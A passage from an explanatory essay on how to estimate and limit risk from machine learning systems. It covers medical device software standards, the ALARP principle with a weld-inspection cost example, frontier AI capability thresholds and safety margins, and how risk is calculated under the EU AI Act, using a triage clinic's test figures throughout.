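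The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had gone further in 2006 with IEC 62304, its standard for medical device software. If a hazard could result from software that didn't meet its specification, the manufacturer had to assume a 100% probability of that failure. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, this caused trouble because a program assumed to always fail will nearly always look too dangerous, especially if it is sold on its own, without hardware to catch its errors.

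Under the assumption, the clinic would estimate 10,000 missed emergencies and 1,000 severe harms a year, whether its model had passed a test of 3,000 emergencies or flagged nothing. The managers could never use these figures to choose between models or to show that a better model had reduced the risk.

Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards group, says the 100% assumption was meant only for sorting software into safety classes. The 2015 amendment removed the general requirement but kept the assumption for classification. The assumption makes more sense there because it prevents a manufacturer from avoiding stricter requirements by predicting that its software will rarely fail. To lower the class, the manufacturer needs protection outside the software, such as a nurse who reads the messages independently.

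For risk estimates, a manufacturer may now use a more realistic probability. The Johner Institute suggests that carefully developed new software should fail in no more than 1 in 100 uses if tests have run nearly all of its relevant code. That figure would be of little use to the clinic, because a model that missed 1 in 100 emergencies would miss 100 a year, ten times the limit. A typical neural network also meets the testing condition easily, because a single message can run nearly all of its code. Its response to the next message depends mostly on numbers it learned in training.

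The consultancy also points out that each probability class in a typical risk table covers about two orders of magnitude, so a rough estimate is enough to choose the class. But a class from 0.0001 to 0.01 would contain both the clinic's mean of 0.00033 and its out-of-scope bound of 0.006, even though the difference between them determines whether the model meets the clinic's limit.

Judging by severity alone also gives a manufacturer no credit for making a severe harm rarer, and it ignores evidence that machine learning developers often have. They expect some errors and test their models on thousands of labelled cases, so they can bound the error rate for cases of that kind. The reasons for relying on severity still apply to inputs that the test didn't cover, such as messages in untested languages.

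The final draft of a further guide, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2025), covers machine learning risks from data management, bias, training and testing, and from retraining a model already in use. It leaves the requirements of the main medical device standard unchanged. Under the draft, developers should set acceptance criteria before they train the model and test it on data they didn't use for training. The clauses on estimating and evaluating risk together take up less than a page, leaving most of the statistical work to the manufacturer.

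According to BSI, the guide does not apply to medical devices that use large language models or generative AI. If the clinic's model is a large language model, its seller would have to apply the general standard without the guide's advice.

### A number and reasonable effort

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK regulatory principle that requires companies to reduce a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk is then "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

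The principle usually applies to risks between two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the figures for the UK nuclear industry. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must show that it has done what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

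A safety argument for a machine learning component can likewise claim both that the error rate is below a fixed target and that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. The stop-sign target from Kläs and colleagues belongs to the first claim. The second claim wouldn't be enough by itself, because the best available recogniser might still miss one stop sign in 200, and a car that relied on it would regularly drive through junctions where it should stop.

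A target alone isn't enough either, because it may be too easy to meet. A common target requires a new system to be at least as safe as current practice. Suppose the clinic were replacing an older model that missed 1 in 100 emergencies. A new model with the same miss rate would meet this target, although that rate is ten times the clinic's limit. Under the second claim, the developers must keep improving the model if they can do so at a reasonable cost.

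The two claims need different evidence. Good training data, a search for better settings and an analysis of early errors help show reasonable effort. Developers usually can't say in advance how much of this work will be enough, so they track the improvement from each measure and stop when more work achieves little. A separate test shows whether the model meets the target. This test doesn't improve the model, so it can't count as effort to reduce the risk.

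The clinic's 95% bound of 0.000998 meets the numerical target for emergencies like those in the test. The filter described earlier, which sends photographs and messages in other languages to a nurse, could lower the wider bound from 0.006 to 0.0015. In the worst case, this would prevent about 45 misses and four or five severe harms a year. If an engineer could build the filter in a week, leaving it out would be hard to justify, even though the model has passed its test.

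This second claim is hard to check because nobody reliably knows how much each safety measure reduces a machine learning system's error rate. A developer can stop early and say that further work wasn't worthwhile, and a regulator may have no comparable system to show otherwise. Records from systems in use would help regulators check such claims.

### Inspecting welds

Di Francesco and colleagues show how to compare effort and benefit in monetary terms. Their model checks X-ray images of welds for cracks, pores and places where the weld metal hasn't penetrated fully. They tested it on 246 images and compared three methods. In the first, an inspector reads every image, at £350 each. In the second, the model makes every decision. In the third, an inspector checks only the images where the model reports a crack or a lack of penetration.

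They treated the model's error probabilities as uncertain, gave them a uniform prior, and combined them with the cost of repairs and failures. The table gives the average cost per image.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Pores | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

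The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector catches many of the model's false alarms. An inspector alone is cheapest for every type of defect because the model sometimes passes a defective weld that later fails. The best method therefore depends on how common defects are. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest average cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

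The figures for lack of penetration depend heavily on the prior. The model recognised all 60 test images with this defect, so the observed error rate would give a cost of £3,000, less than the inspector's £3,350. The uniform prior adds one imaginary result for each of the four possible answers, which gives the model a 1 in 64 chance of passing such a weld as sound. A failure costs £97,500 on average, and this chance of one accounts for nearly all the extra cost. With the same prior, the model would be cheaper than the inspector if it recognised the defect in about 270 test images without an error.

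More testing is most valuable for welds with a lack of penetration, because a better estimate could change the decision about them. For 100 images of such welds, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that further checks of the model would be worth at most £5,107. Under their stopping rule, the model risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once another check would cost more than it is worth.

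Some of the assumptions favour the inspector, who never makes a mistake in this example. Other assumptions depend on whether money can represent the harm. Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, 900 of them sound and the rest divided equally among the three defects. The hybrid would save about £109,000 compared with inspecting everything, even after the expected cost of failures, but it would leave about seven defective welds unrepaired, while a perfect inspector would leave none.

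If a failed weld could kill someone, a regulator might refuse that trade whatever the average saving, which is a good reason to keep a fixed upper limit alongside the cost calculation. A regulator might also interpret "disproportionate" more strictly and require a company to keep checking even when the next check costs slightly more than it saves.

### Capability thresholds

Some harms are so unfamiliar that even a cost calculation would be mostly guesswork. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies could base these thresholds on estimates of risk, but also on a model's capabilities, its safeguards or where it would be used.

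Companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a response when a model reaches them. For example, a developer might require stronger security once a model can give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The assessor has to show whether the model has reached that level and, if it has, that the required safeguards are in place.

Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they explain why a developer might prefer a capability threshold to a risk estimate. Estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may span too wide a range to set a clear limit. In the cyberattack models described earlier, for example, human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold on the increase in risk. A developer can at least test a capability before release. Under the Seoul commitments,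 thresholds should also be checkable, and a test result is easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe.

But the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people have access to a model, not only on what the model can do. Suppose one user in 10 million would try to use a model for an attack, and a tenth of those attempts would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.00001 if 1,000 people have access, and 1 if 100 million people have access to the same model.

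Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds more generally, because they mainly show that a harm is possible and often leave out outside conditions such as who might attack and how well the targets are defended. This makes it hard to decide how strong a safeguard has to be. The US aviation regulator sets a more direct limit for its whole industry: failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers set their own thresholds.

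Developers also respond to their thresholds in different ways. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, reaching a threshold could lead Meta to stop a release or further development, while Anthropic and OpenAI required stronger safeguards as capabilities increased. Two companies could therefore find the same capability and make different decisions, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the companies faced different risks or only followed different rules.

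Another substitute for likelihood is marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline. The baseline might be a world without the model, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before it, and each developer regards 10% as acceptable. After ten releases, the risk would be 2.6 times as high. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this, but applying it would again require estimating the total.

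The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models tries to allow for some of the uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues report that it requires developers to include a safety margin when they apply their acceptance criteria. The margin should account for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lacked such a margin.

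A margin must be large enough to cover the errors it is meant for. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 80 points on a test of dangerous skills and acts once a model scores 75. If better prompting could add 10 points, a model that scored 72 would pass the assessment even though it could reach 82. The developer would need evidence about how much methods like better prompting usually add, just as the clinic needs evidence about how often safety claims turn out to be wrong.

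The code accepts several forms of risk estimate. A developer can give a probability distribution, a table with ranges for probability and damage, a single word such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" with "high impact". This flexibility helps developers avoid false precision when there is little evidence, but two developers could use the same word for very different probabilities.

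### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues found that the European Commission had not presented a specific method for calculating risk. The legal duties depend on the level of risk. The Act prohibits some uses, sets requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most others largely unregulated.

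Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach rather than multiplying probability by severity. Under this approach, a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be, and considers probability only if the harm is severe enough. They point to the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, which applies, with certain exceptions, without any calculation of how often the technology would cause harm. The Act's list of high-risk uses also focuses on areas where the effects could be severe. A low probability can matter later, when a company argues that its particular system poses no significant risk.

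Whether a regulator considers severity or probability first can change which system gets examined. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm with severity 1,000, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of a harm with severity 1. Their expected harms are 0.1 and 0.5, so a regulator who multiplies probability by severity will be more concerned about the second. A regulator who first sets aside every harm with a severity below 100 will examine only the first system, but one who first sets aside every harm with a probability below 1% will not examine it at all.

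Severity-first rules are useful when probability is unknown, but someone still has to measure severity. This is difficult for harms to fundamental rights such as privacy or free expression. An EU court has awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but few people would accept that as the full value of a right to privacy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with a right. This avoids putting a price on privacy, but a ranking alone can't show how many small harms are as bad as one large one.

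Gasiola and colleagues worry most that companies may assess themselves. Under Article 6(3), a company whose system is on the list of high-risk uses can avoid that classification if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The company then has a reason to choose the calculation that gives the lowest figure. It can make a risk look small by stating it per message instead of per year, as in the earlier clinic example. It can also choose a favourable estimator, such as the lower confidence bound, which regulators might otherwise use to avoid unnecessary rules.

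The table combines both choices for the clinic's test, which had no misses in 3,000 emergencies. It is based on the assumption that one miss in ten leads to severe harm.

| Estimate of the miss rate | Chance that the next message leads to severe harm | Chance of at least one severe harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate or lower confidence bound, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean with a uniform prior, 0.00033 | 0.0000017 | 25% |
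| 95% upper bound, 0.0010 | 0.000005 | 63% |

A company could report any figure from 0 to 63% without changing the model or inventing data. If an error-free test had covered only 30 emergencies, the top row would stay the same, but the mean with a uniform prior would put the yearly chance of severe harm at about 97% instead of 25%.

Gasiola and colleagues don't think one interpretation of probability suits every case, and they recommend asking for estimates under several. A regulator who received all the estimates could see how much the result depended on the company's choices. To compare companies, the regulator would also need to specify the event, the period and the confidence level before the companies ran their tests.
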